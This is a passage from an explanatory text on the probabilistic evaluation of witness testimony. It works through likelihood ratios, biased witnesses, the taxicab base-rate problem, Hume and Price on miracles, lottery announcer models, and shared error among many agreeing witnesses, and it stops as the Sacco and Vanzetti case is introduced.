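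| h | f | h/f | L for guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0 | unlimited | 20 | 0.69 |

Raising the witness's hit rate, h, from 0.8 to 1 makes her report only slightly stronger evidence if she still reports the accused falsely 10 per cent of the time. Lowering her false-positive rate, f, to 0.01 helps far more. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by f shows that the probability depends on h and f only through the ratio h/f. Raising h from 0.8 can increase this ratio by at most a quarter, but cutting f to a tenth or a hundredth of its value multiplies it by 10 or 100. If f is 0, her report is as good as a perfect witness's for any h above 0, so it doesn't matter how often she would have missed him.

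The jurors can also consider how she might come to report an innocent man. With f at 0.1, the probability that he was there innocently and she reported it correctly is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04. The probability that he was elsewhere and she reported him falsely is 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.095. About 70 per cent of such reports against innocent men would therefore be false, so the defence should concentrate on whether she was mistaken or lying.

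With f at 0.01, the probability of a false report is only 0.0095, and most of the doubt comes from the chance that he was in the street innocently. More evidence about her eyesight would add little, but evidence about why he might have been there could change the result greatly. If he lived in the street and would have been there half the time anyway, L would fall from 16 to 2.

Only the ratio of h to f matters here, so a forensic expert can give the jurors that ratio alone. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (Bergstra, 2018) describes how the expert can supply the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury can apply it to their own prior odds. Bergstra starts by asking why experts don't state the two probabilities separately. With this formula, the jurors would gain nothing from knowing both, provided the rates don't depend on guilt.

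The jurors do need separate values for P(E|H) and P(E|not-H), however, not just their ratio. Schum and Martin point out that 0.40/0.10 and 0.04/0.01 both equal 4 but lead to different values of L. Suppose a dealer with the same h and f as the shopkeeper testifies that the accused bought cartridges that afternoon. If 40 per cent of guilty men and 10 per cent of innocent men would have bought them, L is 2.2. If only 4 per cent and 1 per cent would have, L is 1.2. The purchase itself would be equally strong evidence in both cases, but a report of a rarer purchase is more likely to be false.

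### When guilt affects what the witness says

A witness who knows who fired the shot may report the accused's presence differently depending on whether the accused is guilty, while a passer-by who knows nothing about the shot probably will not. Schum and Martin therefore give a fuller formula in which the hit rate and the false-positive rate can each take one value if the accused is guilty and another if he is innocent. Only three of these four rates matter here, because the accused cannot have fired the shot without being in the street.

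Each of the table's three middle columns gives the probability that the witness reports his presence. P(E|not-H) is still 0.05 and the prior odds are still 1 to 9.

| Witness | If he fired | If innocent but there | If innocent and elsewhere | L for guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral passer-by | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| Mother of the only other suspect | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
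| Friend with a troubled conscience | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 31 | 0.77 |
| Forgetful friend who would cover up for him | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The mother has a reason to blame the accused only if he is innocent, because in that case her own son fired the shot. She would then often say the accused was in the street when he was not, so her report is very weak evidence against him.

The friend with a troubled conscience would rather not get the accused into trouble and usually wouldn't mention an innocent visit to the street, but is more likely to feel obliged to speak if the accused fired the shot. The friend's decision to speak is therefore itself evidence of guilt, which is why the report has a likelihood ratio of 31, while certain proof of the accused's presence would have a ratio of only 20. Schum and Martin found that testimony against a witness's own preference can justifiably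 count for more than the same testimony from a neutral witness.

How much more depends on the witness's reasons. The forgetful friend also prefers not to incriminate the accused, but he mixes up the evenings they spent together, and he would usually keep quiet about this evening if he knew the accused had fired the shot. His report raises the probability that the accused was in the street from 0.145 to 0.22 but slightly lowers the probability of guilt, because he would probably not have made it if the accused were guilty. Schum and Martin warn that a report can make presence more likely, and presence can make guilt more likely, without the report making guilt more likely. Jurors therefore need to ask what a witness knows about the crime as well as which side the witness favours.

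Schum and Martin call a witness biased if she has a preference for or against giving certain testimony. A friend who is eager to help the accused is biased in this sense, but she may still be telling the truth.

A refusal to answer can also be evidence. If a witness truly cannot remember whether the accused was there, the witness is equally likely to say so whether the accused is guilty or innocent, so L is 1. But suppose a friend would claim to have forgotten 60 per cent of the time if the accused was guilty and 2 per cent of the time if he was innocent. L would then be 30, which is again higher than the ratio for proof that the accused was there. Schum and Martin reached the same general conclusion about evasive answers, silence and failure to produce evidence.

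These numbers are even harder to defend than a single h and f, because few jurors know how often the friends of guilty men pretend to forget. If the friend with a troubled conscience would mention an innocent visit 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, the ratio falls from 31 to 20. A juror who has no reason to choose one percentage over the other shouldn't rely on the difference between the two ratios.

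### Choosing the prior

The probabilities of guilt in both tables also depend on the prior odds of 1 to 9. D'Agostini uses the two kinds of box described earlier to show how much a prior can matter. Drawing a white ball multiplies the odds on the all-white box by 13. The probability of the all-white box is then 93 per cent if the two kinds were equally probable beforehand, 50 per cent if it was 13 times less probable than the other, and 99.4 per cent if it was 13 times more probable.

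A juror who refuses to choose a prior still uses one implicitly. Turning the shopkeeper's ratio of 5.9 directly into a probability gives 0.86, which is correct only if guilt and innocence were equally probable before she spoke.

The prior should reflect all the evidence except the report, with each item counted once. If the police arrested the accused only because the shopkeeper named him, raising the prior because of his arrest would count her report twice.

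The Houston estimate that 35 per cent of line-ups contained the culprit raises the same difficulty. Combined with the ratio of 9.5 from the staged-crime experiment, it would give a probability of 0.84 that an identified suspect is guilty. This might be reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the case. But the police have reasons for putting a man in a line-up, and jurors who started from the 35 per cent figure and later heard those reasons as evidence would count them twice. They would also be treating police suspicion as evidence against him, which judges commonly tell juries not to do.

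### The taxicab problem

The best-known dispute about which prior to use concerns the cab problem. The standard answer of 0.41 uses the blue cabs' share of the city's fleet as the prior. The witness's report multiplies the prior odds of 15 to 85 by 4, which gives posterior odds of 12 to 17.

L. Jonathan Cohen, whose method of testing generalisations Schum adapted, rejected this answer. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen 2008, first published in 1981), he warned that psychologists risked underestimating people's natural powers of reasoning. The legal scholar Alex Stein defends Cohen's view of the cab problem in *A Liberal Challenge to Behavioral Economics*. On his account, people who answer 80 per cent assume that the number of blue cabs in the city has no causal effect on how well the witness sees colours. They therefore ignore the proportion of blue cabs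 and start from even odds, which the witness's report changes to 4 to 1.

The assumption about eyesight is correct, but it doesn't justify even odds, because the proportion of blue cabs affects how many "blue" reports are true. If only one cab in a thousand were blue and the witness saw all thousand, he would probably call about 200 of the 999 green cabs blue. Starting from even odds would still give a probability of 0.8 that any cab he called blue was blue.

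Stein also suggests that people may accept the low prior and still reach 0.8 if they think the likelihood ratio is high enough. The ratio would have to be about 23. With a hit rate of 0.8, this means the witness would call only 3.5 per cent of green cabs blue, but the court's test found that he did so 20 per cent of the time.

Cohen's objection is more persuasive when it concerns the accident. A company's share of the city's cabs may differ from its share of the cabs on the road at night, or of the cabs that hit people and drive away. If all the blue cabs worked at night but only one green cab in five did, the prior odds would be 15 to 17 and the probability of blue would be 0.78, almost the popular answer. *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs*, a statistics blog post, notes that the problem is not fully specified mathematically and that the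 usual solution relies on unstated assumptions of independence or random sampling. In effect, the usual solution treats the cab in the accident as a random draw from the city's fleet.

Kahneman's second version, in *Kahneman on taxis* (2012), partly meets this objection. The two companies have equal numbers of cabs, but green cabs cause 85 per cent of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the prior now comes from each company's share of accidents instead of its share of cabs. People tend to ignore the 85 per cent in the first version but use it in the second, apparently because there it suggests that the green company's drivers are more dangerous.

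*Instructions for The Cab Problem*, written for participants in an experiment, goes further. The prior is the blue cabs' share of the city's night-time accidents over the previous two years, and each witness has taken a test at night with 100 blue and 100 green cabs. The test also removes an ambiguity that Stein found in the original problem, which was whether the court had already allowed for the city's mix of cabs when it called the witness 80 per cent accurate. The experiment used four different shares. For a witness who is right about each colour 80 per cent of the time, they give these results:

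| Blue cabs' share of night-time accidents | Probability that the cab was blue |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.90 |
| 85% | 0.96 |

A critic could still ask whether the two companies' drivers are equally likely to flee after an accident, but would need a reason to think the figure for hit-and-run accidents alone would be different.

Cohen had another argument, which Stein also defends. Ordinary probability calculations assume that the evidence specifies all the relevant facts. Cohen proposed a second kind of probability, which he called Baconian after Francis Bacon, that grades how fully the evidence covers those facts. On this view, people who believe the witness may be judging how well the evidence supports this particular identification. That is worth judging, and it resembles Keynes's weight of evidence. But Baconian probability, like Cohen's method of testing generalisations,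 produces only a ranking, so it can't show that 80 per cent is the right answer.

Other critics have questioned how much the experiments prove. Koehler, in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argues that psychologists have oversold the claim that people wrongly ignore background proportions, or base rates. The philosopher Isaac Levi also rejected the standard treatment of the cab problem. Some psychologists took such critics to be simply trying to make people's answers look more rational. Okasha (2001), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, replies that these psychologists misunderstood Levi's reasons.

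*Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a reply to Koehler, distinguishes between allowing people to adopt a base rate as their probability and requiring them to do so. It also allows for probabilities that have no single definite value. This approach is sensible for the original problem. Jurors who know only the sizes of the fleets have better grounds for a prior of 0.15 than for one of 0.5, because 0.5 leaves out the only information they have about the cabs. If they have some reason to think that most green cabs stay off the road at night, but don't know how many do, they can use a range of priors. Priors from 0.15 to 0.47, the figure in the night-shift example, give probabilities from 0.41 to 0.78. That range includes 0.5, the usual threshold in a civil case, so the companies' duty rosters for that night could decide the outcome.

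## Reports of improbable events

In the cab problem, one fallible witness raised the probability of a blue cab from 0.15 to 0.41. Some reports concern events with far lower prior probabilities, and writers on testimony have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a witness can make such an event credible. Most of their examples are miracles and lotteries, but the question also arises in court, because before anyone gives evidence it is very improbable that a particular person committed a particular crime.

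### Hume's maxim and Price's lottery

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that trust in testimony rests on experience, which also teaches people which events are rare. When a witness reports a rare event, experience of witnesses supports the report, but experience of events counts against it. The more unusual the event, the more this weakens the testimony. Hume quoted the Roman saying "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato," which refers to a statesman famous for his honesty.

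Miracles are the extreme case. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and uniform experience supports those laws. His maxim was that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask which was more probable, that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the man had really revived. He also expected false reports because people enjoy surprise and wonder, and because a religious enthusiast may imagine things or lie for a holy cause.

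Richard Price, a minister who also wrote on probability, replied to Hume in 1767. He had earlier published the essay by Thomas Bayes that gave Bayes's rule its name. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes Price's reply as using Bayes's results against Hume. The philosopher John Earman reprints the reply and examines its mathematics in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000).

Price read Hume as comparing how improbable the event is with how improbable it is that the witness is wrong. In a large lottery, the odds against any particular result are far greater than the odds against an error in a newspaper, yet an ordinary newspaper report convinces people of the result. Under Hume's rule, as Price read it, nobody should believe such a report. Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine stories of uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets. Rejecting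 all nine because such events are rarer than newspaper errors would mean rejecting about six true stories.

Price concluded that improbability "as such" does not make testimony less accurate. He held that if a witness has no motive to lie and is mistaken one time in ten, whatever the witness reports has a probability of 0.9, however improbable it was before the report. This holds for lotteries but not in general.

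### How many false reports were possible

The French mathematician Condorcet, in *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités* (1783), calculated how far one witness should change the probability of an extraordinary event. If p is the prior probability of the event and h is the probability that the witness is right, his formula is

P(E|E*) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

This is Bayes's rule with f set at 1 − h. In Condorcet's example, the event has a prior probability of one in a million and the witness is right 999 times in 1,000. After the witness reports the event, its probability is slightly less than one in a thousand.

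McGrew's fair lottery has 100 tickets and an announcer who is right with a probability of 0.75. If he says that ticket 1 won, the formula gives 0.0075 / (0.0075 + 0.2475), or about 0.03. The formula gives the same answer for any other ticket, so nobody could ever believe him, even though he is right three times in four.

The mistake is in the value of f. If the witness's errors are spread evenly over the 99 wrong numbers, f for ticket 1 is 0.25/99 and the likelihood ratio is 297, as calculated earlier. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 297 gives odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

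Condorcet would not have accepted 0.03 either. For a lottery, he used a prior of 1/2 because he compared the ticket with one other ticket instead of with all the rest. His *Suite du mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités* (1784) generalized this rule to compare the event's probability with the average probability of its alternatives. The general rule always gives the same result as dividing f equally among the possible wrong answers. But 1/2 is not the probability that a ticket wins a 100-ticket lottery, so it is clearer to keep the true prior and correct f.

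Hume's maxim also holds in the lottery case if it is taken to compare the probability of a false report naming ticket 1 with that of a true one. The probability that ticket 1 lost and the witness names it is 0.99 × 0.25/99, or 0.0025. The probability that it won and he names it is 0.0075. The false report is less probable, so Hume could believe the witness. Read this way, the maxim is correct, but it only restates Bayes's rule and doesn't rule out belief in any particular event.

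Condorcet's formula does apply when there is only one possible wrong answer. Price imagined someone drawing a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. He claimed that if his witness, who is wrong one time in ten, reported a black ball, the probability that it was black would be 0.9. In 1,000 such draws, the witness would correctly report about 9 of the 10 black balls but would also call about 99 of the 990 white balls black. Only 9 of these 108 reports of black would be true, so the probability is 0.08. Earman gives a similar example from the mathematician Laplace, with one white ball and 999 black ones, in which the same error rate means that only one in 112 reports of white is true. Like Levin with the blue cab, Price mistakenly assumed that the share of true reports stays the same however rare the event is.

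Many cases fall between these two. The table varies how often a wrong announcement names ticket 1, with the same 100-ticket lottery and 75 per cent accuracy.

| Share of wrong announcements that name ticket 1 when it lost | f | Likelihood ratio | Probability that ticket 1 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 99 | 0.0025 | 297 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.025 | 30 | 0.23 |
| 4 in 10 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| All | 0.25 | 3 | 0.03 |

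Price understood that this share can vary. He noted that people would readily believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally probable. He reasoned that someone who wanted to cause surprise would be more likely to make up the story about number 1. Similarly, friends who had bet on a number would doubt a man who knew of the bet and reported that the number had come up, but they would believe a stranger who did not know of the bet.

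The way the police question a witness can have the same effect. Suppose a robber must be one of 100 men in a village, all equally likely, and a witness who knows them says without prompting that it was Smith. If she names the right man 75 per cent of the time and her mistakes are spread evenly among the others, the probability that it was Smith is 0.75. Suppose instead that the police show her only Smith and ask whether he was the robber. If she answers such questions correctly 75 per cent of the time and says yes, the probability is only 0.03. In practice, she would probably be more likely to mistake men who look like the robber for him. McGrew accepts that people often have only a vague idea of how many false stories a witness could have told.

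### Improbable in detail and improbable by type

Besides the probability of the event, McGrew's paper considers how an improbable report affects the witness's credibility. The model starts with the probability that the witness will speak truly on this occasion and updates it once he makes a specific report. The rates h and f stay fixed during the calculation, but the updated figure can become part of his record and affect how much people trust him next time. Witnesses in the model must answer, because silence would complicate both rates.

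The probability that the lottery announcer reports "ticket 1" is 0.01 whether he speaks truly or falsely, so his naming that ticket is no evidence about whether he is telling the truth. The probability that he is telling the truth therefore stays at 0.75. The probability that ticket 1 won rises from 0.01 to 0.75, because his report is true if and only if ticket 1 won.

A second witness with the same accuracy, who has not heard the first, then says that ticket 2 won. There are three ways in which this could have happened:

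- Ticket 1 won, and the second witness is wrong: 0.75 × 0.25/99 = 0.00189.
- Ticket 2 won, and the first witness is wrong: 0.25/99 × 0.75 = 0.00189.
- Another ticket won, and both are wrong: 98 × 0.25/99 × 0.25/99 = 0.00062.

Dividing each figure by the total gives a probability of 0.429 for ticket 1, 0.429 for ticket 2 and 0.142 for all the others together. The second witness's report lowers the probability that he is telling the truth from 0.75 to 0.429, and raises the probability that ticket 2 won from 0.0025 to 0.429. The report is therefore strong evidence that ticket 2 won, although a different ticket probably won.

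The second witness loses credibility because ticket 2 was already less likely to have won than ticket 1. A truthful second witness would probably have named ticket 1 as well. McGrew calls an outcome improbable by type if its prior is below 1/n, where n is the number of possible outcomes. Meeting a neighbour with a collie called Daisy or a Pekingese called Ralph is improbable only because the description is so specific, whereas meeting one with an elephant called Daisy is improbable by type.

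One of McGrew's reviewers raised a difficulty. Suppose 98 of the tickets are blue and two, numbers 99 and 100, are red. A report that ticket 99 won implies that a red ticket won, which had a prior probability of only 0.02. McGrew replies, correctly, that the report still isn't improbable by type, because ticket 99 was as likely to win as any other. Surprisingly, if the witness names ticket 99, the probability that a red ticket won is just over 0.75. If he says only that the winner was red, and is right about each colour 75 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.06. The probabilities differ because a mistake about the number would rarely lead him to say "99", whereas a mistake about a blue ticket's colour must lead him to say "red".

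Condorcet had already applied a similar distinction to Roman history. Critics had faulted Voltaire for doubting the traditional account of Rome's seven kings because their reigns were improbably long. Condorcet calculated that the probability of the reigns totalling exactly 257 years was only about 0.0008. But there were 414 possible totals, so this one was about a third as probable as the average. Using that ratio, the testimony of a historian who is right 99 times in 100 would make the total 0.97 probable. Condorcet assigned a much lower prior, about two in a million, to the story that a razor had cut through a whetstone in front of one of the kings. The same historian's testimony would raise that only to about 0.0002.

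### A witness with an interest

McGrew next considers a witness whose brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she doesn't announce it. But she also has scruples about lying and fears legal trouble. She announces the winner correctly 85 per cent of the time if it is ticket 1 and 75 per cent of the time otherwise. If ticket 1 lost and she speaks falsely, she names it 40 per cent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to name any of the other 98 wrong numbers.

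If she says that ticket 1, her brother's, won, h is 0.85 and f is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. The likelihood ratio is only 8.5, and the probability that ticket 1 won is 0.079. If she says that ticket 2 won, her report is stronger evidence than a neutral witness's. She would wrongly name ticket 2 only about 15 times in 10,000, because so many of her false reports would name ticket 1. The likelihood ratio is 490, and the probability that ticket 2 won is 0.83.

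The last row of the table gives ticket 1 a prior of 0.75, perhaps because another witness has already named it.

| Witness | Ticket named | Prior for that ticket | Probability of a true report before the witness speaks | Both probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcer | 1 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second announcer | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Sister | 1 | 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.079 |
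| Sister | 2 | 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.83 |
| Sister, with ticket 1 the favourite | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.825 | 0.56 |

In the last row, the sister loses some credibility even though she spoke against her interest, because she contradicted what people had good reason to believe. Her report still makes ticket 2 more probable than ticket 1, whose probability falls from 0.75 to 0.33. If another independent witness then named ticket 2, the probability that the sister had told the truth would be 0.997.

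### Objections and a rival model

McGrew wrote partly in answer to two philosophers who side with Hume, Robert Fogelin and J. L. Mackie. Fogelin distinguishes a direct method of judging testimony, based on the witness's honesty and interests, from a reverse method, in which we judge the witness by the improbability of the story. He holds that the reverse method takes over when an event is extremely improbable, as he thinks every miracle is. His example is Henry, who tells one mildly surprising story after another about meeting celebrities. Eventually nobody would believe any of them on Henry's word alone, and Fogelin attributes this to their "sheer improbability".

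The lottery example shows that improbability alone can't explain why Henry loses credibility. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, argues that Henry loses it because he tells several stories about unconnected events, much as he would if he claimed to have won several lotteries. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest man has a one in ten chance of having each such story to tell, and that one man in a hundred makes them up freely. The probability that Henry is honest is then 0.91 after one story, 0.50 after two and 0.09 after three.

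Fogelin is right that an improbable story can count against the person who tells it. McGrew agrees that this happens when the story reports an improbable type of event, and for that reason warns defenders of miracles that the lottery is an imperfect analogy. But Fogelin overlooks that the same report can make the event much more probable.

Mackie makes the narrower claim that people who do not already believe in God should give any miracle such a low prior that a mistake, a lie or a natural explanation will always be more likely. McGrew's model allows this, because a low enough prior can outweigh any fixed likelihood ratio. But "always" is harder to defend, since it requires that no witness could ever have a low enough f.

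Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a rival model in 2003. As McGrew describes it, a reliable witness always tells the truth and an unreliable one picks an answer at random. In this model too, the announcer of a fair lottery neither gains nor loses credibility. If the probability that he is reliable is about 0.747, and an unreliable announcer is equally likely to name any of the 100 tickets, h and f are the same as in McGrew's model. Each ticket then has the same probability in both models, even after the second witness contradicts the first.

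McGrew objects that real witnesses are never perfect, so the probability that one is "reliable" in this sense would be close to 0. This objection is weaker if "reliable" describes a single occasion, because a fallible person may well have read the winning number correctly this time. McGrew's other, more serious objection is that a witness who goes wrong seldom answers at random, and that Bovens and Hartmann give no guidance on someone like the sister, whose false answers favour one ticket.

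### What is left to the prior

A report makes an event more probable than not only if its likelihood ratio is greater than the prior odds against the event. If the prior is one in a million and h, the probability of the report if the event happened, is 0.9, then f, the probability of the report if it didn't happen, must be below about nine in ten million. Earman uses this to distinguish two readings of the saying about Cato. For any witness who might lie or be mistaken, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. But as long as a story's prior is above zero, some possible witness could make it credible.

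Early editions of Hume's text denied that testimony for a miracle could ever amount to a probability, while the 1768 edition said only that it never had. Earman considers whether Price prompted the change but finds the evidence unclear. The later wording makes a claim about actual witnesses, which people can investigate by checking how often such witnesses falsely report miracles. Here too, the frequency depends on the class of witnesses chosen. Religious enthusiasts in general may often report false miracles, while people determined to keep false miracles out of the record may rarely do so.

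Long experience can lower a prior without reducing it to zero. A person who has no initial view of the rate and sees n cases without the event gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next case. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, points out that people mostly know of those n cases from others' reports rather than their own observation. If witnesses reported no event in all n cases, the event must be rare, but false reports of it must be rare too. In Palonen's model the two effects balance, and as n grows, the probability of the event after a single report of it approaches 0.5. If there have also been three reports of the event known to be false, the probability approaches about 0.2.

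Palonen concludes that people should be more open-minded about uncommon events, but the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Palonen assumes that witnesses are as likely to be wrong about a rare event as about a common one, and that all rates of the event from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. If someone instead starts with even a small probability that the event is impossible, the limit is 0 rather than 0.5. Hume would probably have insisted on starting that way for a violation of a law of nature.

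The calculations can't settle that disagreement because they take the prior as given, but other evidence sometimes can. Hume says that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly" because nothing in his experience resembled it. The reports were true, and the prince's experience was a poor guide because it all came from a warm climate. If he had learned how much colder other countries were, he would have had reason to raise his prior for frost before considering whether to trust the people who reported it.

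## Combining several witnesses: the Sacco and Vanzetti evidence

If several travellers had told Hume's Indian prince about frost, he would have had to decide how much more their agreement was worth than one traveller's word. The calculation is easy when the reports are conditionally independent, because the probability that two witnesses both report the event E is then the product of their hit rates if it happened and of their false-positive rates if it did not. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply:

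posterior odds = (h₁/f₁) × (h₂/f₂) × … × prior odds

Three witnesses with the shopkeeper's original rates, 0.8 and 0.2, multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If the prior odds that the accused was in the street are 1 to 4, the posterior odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Ten such witnesses would multiply the odds by more than a million, enough to make a one-in-a-million event slightly more probable than not.

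### Witnesses for and against

Laplace worked out what happens when witnesses disagree. Sheynin (2017), in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*, gives his formula for an event that m witnesses confirm and n witnesses deny. Each witness is right with the same probability p, and the event has a prior probability of 1/2:

P = p^(m−n) / [p^(m−n) + (1−p)^(m−n)]

Each confirmation multiplies the odds by p/(1−p) and each denial divides them by the same amount, so one confirmation and one denial cancel out. If p is 0.8, the event has a probability of 0.985 whether three witnesses confirm it and none deny it, or 103 confirm it and 100 deny it.

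The second figure is not believable. If 203 witnesses were each independently right 80 per cent of the time, about 162 would be right, and a split of 103 to 100 would almost never happen. The split is strong evidence that p is not 0.8, or that something misled many of the witnesses at once.

For opposing reports to cancel, each witness must also be as accurate when the event happened as when it did not. The cautious witness from earlier reports the accused's presence 40 per cent of the time if he was there and 10 per cent if he was not. Her yes has a likelihood ratio of 4, but her no has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. If one such witness says yes and another says no, the odds that the accused was there still rise by a factor of 2.7.

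Poisson, in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (1837, English translation 2019), allowed the event to have any prior probability. He took the witnesses one at a time, using the probability after each report as the prior for the next. This is still the most convenient method, and it easily accommodates different rates for each witness.

### Cournot's doubts

The French mathematician and philosopher Antoine Augustin Cournot knew these formulas but doubted that anyone could use them. His first objection, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (Cournot, 2013), a translation of his 1843 book, is that finding out how often a witness is right would require a long series of that witness's statements and a way of telling which were true.

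Cournot saw a way around the second requirement. Suppose that the same three people testify together about a great many events, and that each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each will be the odd one out in 16 per cent of cases, and all three will agree in 52 per cent. If the witnesses are right more often than wrong, an observer could calculate the 80 per cent from these percentages alone, without learning the truth in any case. But the method needs a record of the same witnesses testifying together many times, and Cournot thought that such statistics were impossible to collect in practice.

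He also denied that a witness has one rate for all subjects. Prejudice, partisanship and a fondness for marvellous stories mislead people about some subjects more than others, usually without their noticing.

Cournot's work on judges shows that agreement can be weaker evidence of accuracy when errors are not independent. If two equally good judges agree in 82 per cent of cases and err independently, each must be right 90 per cent of the time. But suppose both judges are always right in the 64 per cent of cases that are clear, and can only guess at the rest. They will still agree in 82 per cent of cases, but each will be right only 82 per cent of the time. Cournot calculated that the true figure could not be lower than about 81 per cent, as long as the judges did no worse than guess in any kind of case. When a whole class of cases misleads nearly every judge, they do worse than guess, and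 their mistakes cannot be detected from how often they agree.

Laplace also had a formula for chains of witnesses, where each person repeats what the last one said. With the rates of 0.86 and 0.14 used earlier for the shopkeeper and her customer, a message that passes through ten people has only a 0.52 probability of being right. Cournot complained that such calculations assume a "fictitious independence" between facts that are really connected. His complaint applies at least as well to witnesses who testify side by side.

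### A mistake that everyone shares

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something makes every witness say the accused was in the street, whether he was or not. A newspaper may have printed his photograph, or a police officer may have told them all whom to expect. Otherwise the witnesses are independent, with h at 0.8 and f at 0.2. The likelihood ratio for n witnesses who all say yes is then

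(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

The last two columns of the table use prior odds of 1 to 4.

| Witnesses, all saying yes | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of shared error | Probability that he was there | Probability that the shared cause was at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 64 | 9.3 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 256 | 8.5 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
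| 10 | about 1 million | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.96 |

Three witnesses who all say yes multiply the odds that the accused was in the street by about 9 instead of 64, and ten multiply them by less than a single witness does. Even if he was there, ten independent witnesses would all say yes only 11 per cent of the time, because each of them misses him one time in five. When the shared cause operates, all ten say yes every time. A longer run of yeses is therefore more likely to come from the shared cause, and if it does, the reports are no evidence of where he was.

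The ratio falls only if witnesses would sometimes miss the event. If h were 1, it would keep rising towards 20, the reciprocal of 5 per cent. This is why it is suspicious when twenty people all recognise the same stranger across a dark street, but not when twenty people all say they heard an explosion next door.

After hearing three witnesses, jurors would learn more by investigating a possible shared cause of the testimony than by hearing a fourth witness, who would add little. Suppose they could establish that the witnesses had seen no photograph and had not spoken to one another, reducing the probability of a shared cause from 5 per cent to half of one per cent. The likelihood ratio for three witnesses would then rise from 9.3 to 40.

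### Unanimous line-ups

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect in police line-ups. They took their rates from an earlier staged-crime experiment, in which 52 per cent of witnesses picked the culprit when he was present and 80 per cent picked somebody when he was absent. At the second rate, an innocent suspect in a line-up of six has a 13 per cent chance of being picked by any one witness. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

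With a prior of 0.5, the probability of guilt peaks at about 0.94 after three unanimous identifications and then falls. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes after five identifications, and ten unanimous identifications are still weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried most capital cases with 23 judges, and if all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. Their model of these trials uses error rates that another researcher had estimated for modern juries. Each judge convicts a guilty defendant 75 per cent of the time and an innocent one 14 per cent of the time, but in one trial in a hundred, biased proceedings lead each judge to convict 95 per cent of the time. If half of all defendants are guilty, the probability of guilt after a unanimous vote to convict is only about 0.59.

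This may overstate how wise the rule was. The calculation assumes that 23 judges who hear the same evidence err independently, which implies that they would almost never all convict even a plainly guilty man. As Cournot saw, cases differ. When the proof is overwhelming, nearly every judge will convict, so unanimity is no surprise. Gunn and colleagues admit that communication between the judges would prevent full independence, and claim only that the rule has a sound statistical basis under reasonable assumptions. The Talmud's own explanation, which they quote, is instead that the court must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

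A single dissenter can be reassuring, but how much depends on what the shared cause does. In the street example the cause makes every witness say yes, so if nine say yes and one says no, the cause cannot have operated, and the ratio is 65,536. If the cause instead made each witness say yes only 90 per cent of the time, it would often produce nine yeses and one no. The ratio would then be 14, compared with 6.9 if all ten said yes.

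Gunn and colleagues also point out that real biases vary in strength and the results depend heavily on how common each strength is. If a biased procedure still leaves witnesses slightly more likely to pick a guilty man than an innocent one, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as more of them agree. A court cannot learn from any of this how large the chance of shared error is. The curve's general shape is more reliable than any exact value on it, and a peak after three to five witnesses is well within the range of an ordinary trial.

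### The South Braintree murder

Reports can also be dependent because they overlap. If one witness says that a man was in a room and another says that somebody was in the room, the second report adds nothing for someone who fully believes the first. Kadane and Schum (1996) analyzed this and other kinds of dependence in a real case in *A probabilistic analysis of the Sacco and Vanzetti evidence*.

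On 15 April 1920, two payroll guards, Alessandro Berardelli and Frederick Parmenter, were carrying more than 15,000 dollars between two shoe factories in South Braintree, Massachusetts. Two men who had been leaning against a pipe-rail fence fatally shot both guards and escaped with three others in a car. A jury convicted the anarchists Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti in July 1921, and the state executed them in August 1927. Many writers consider the case one of the worst miscarriages of justice in American history.

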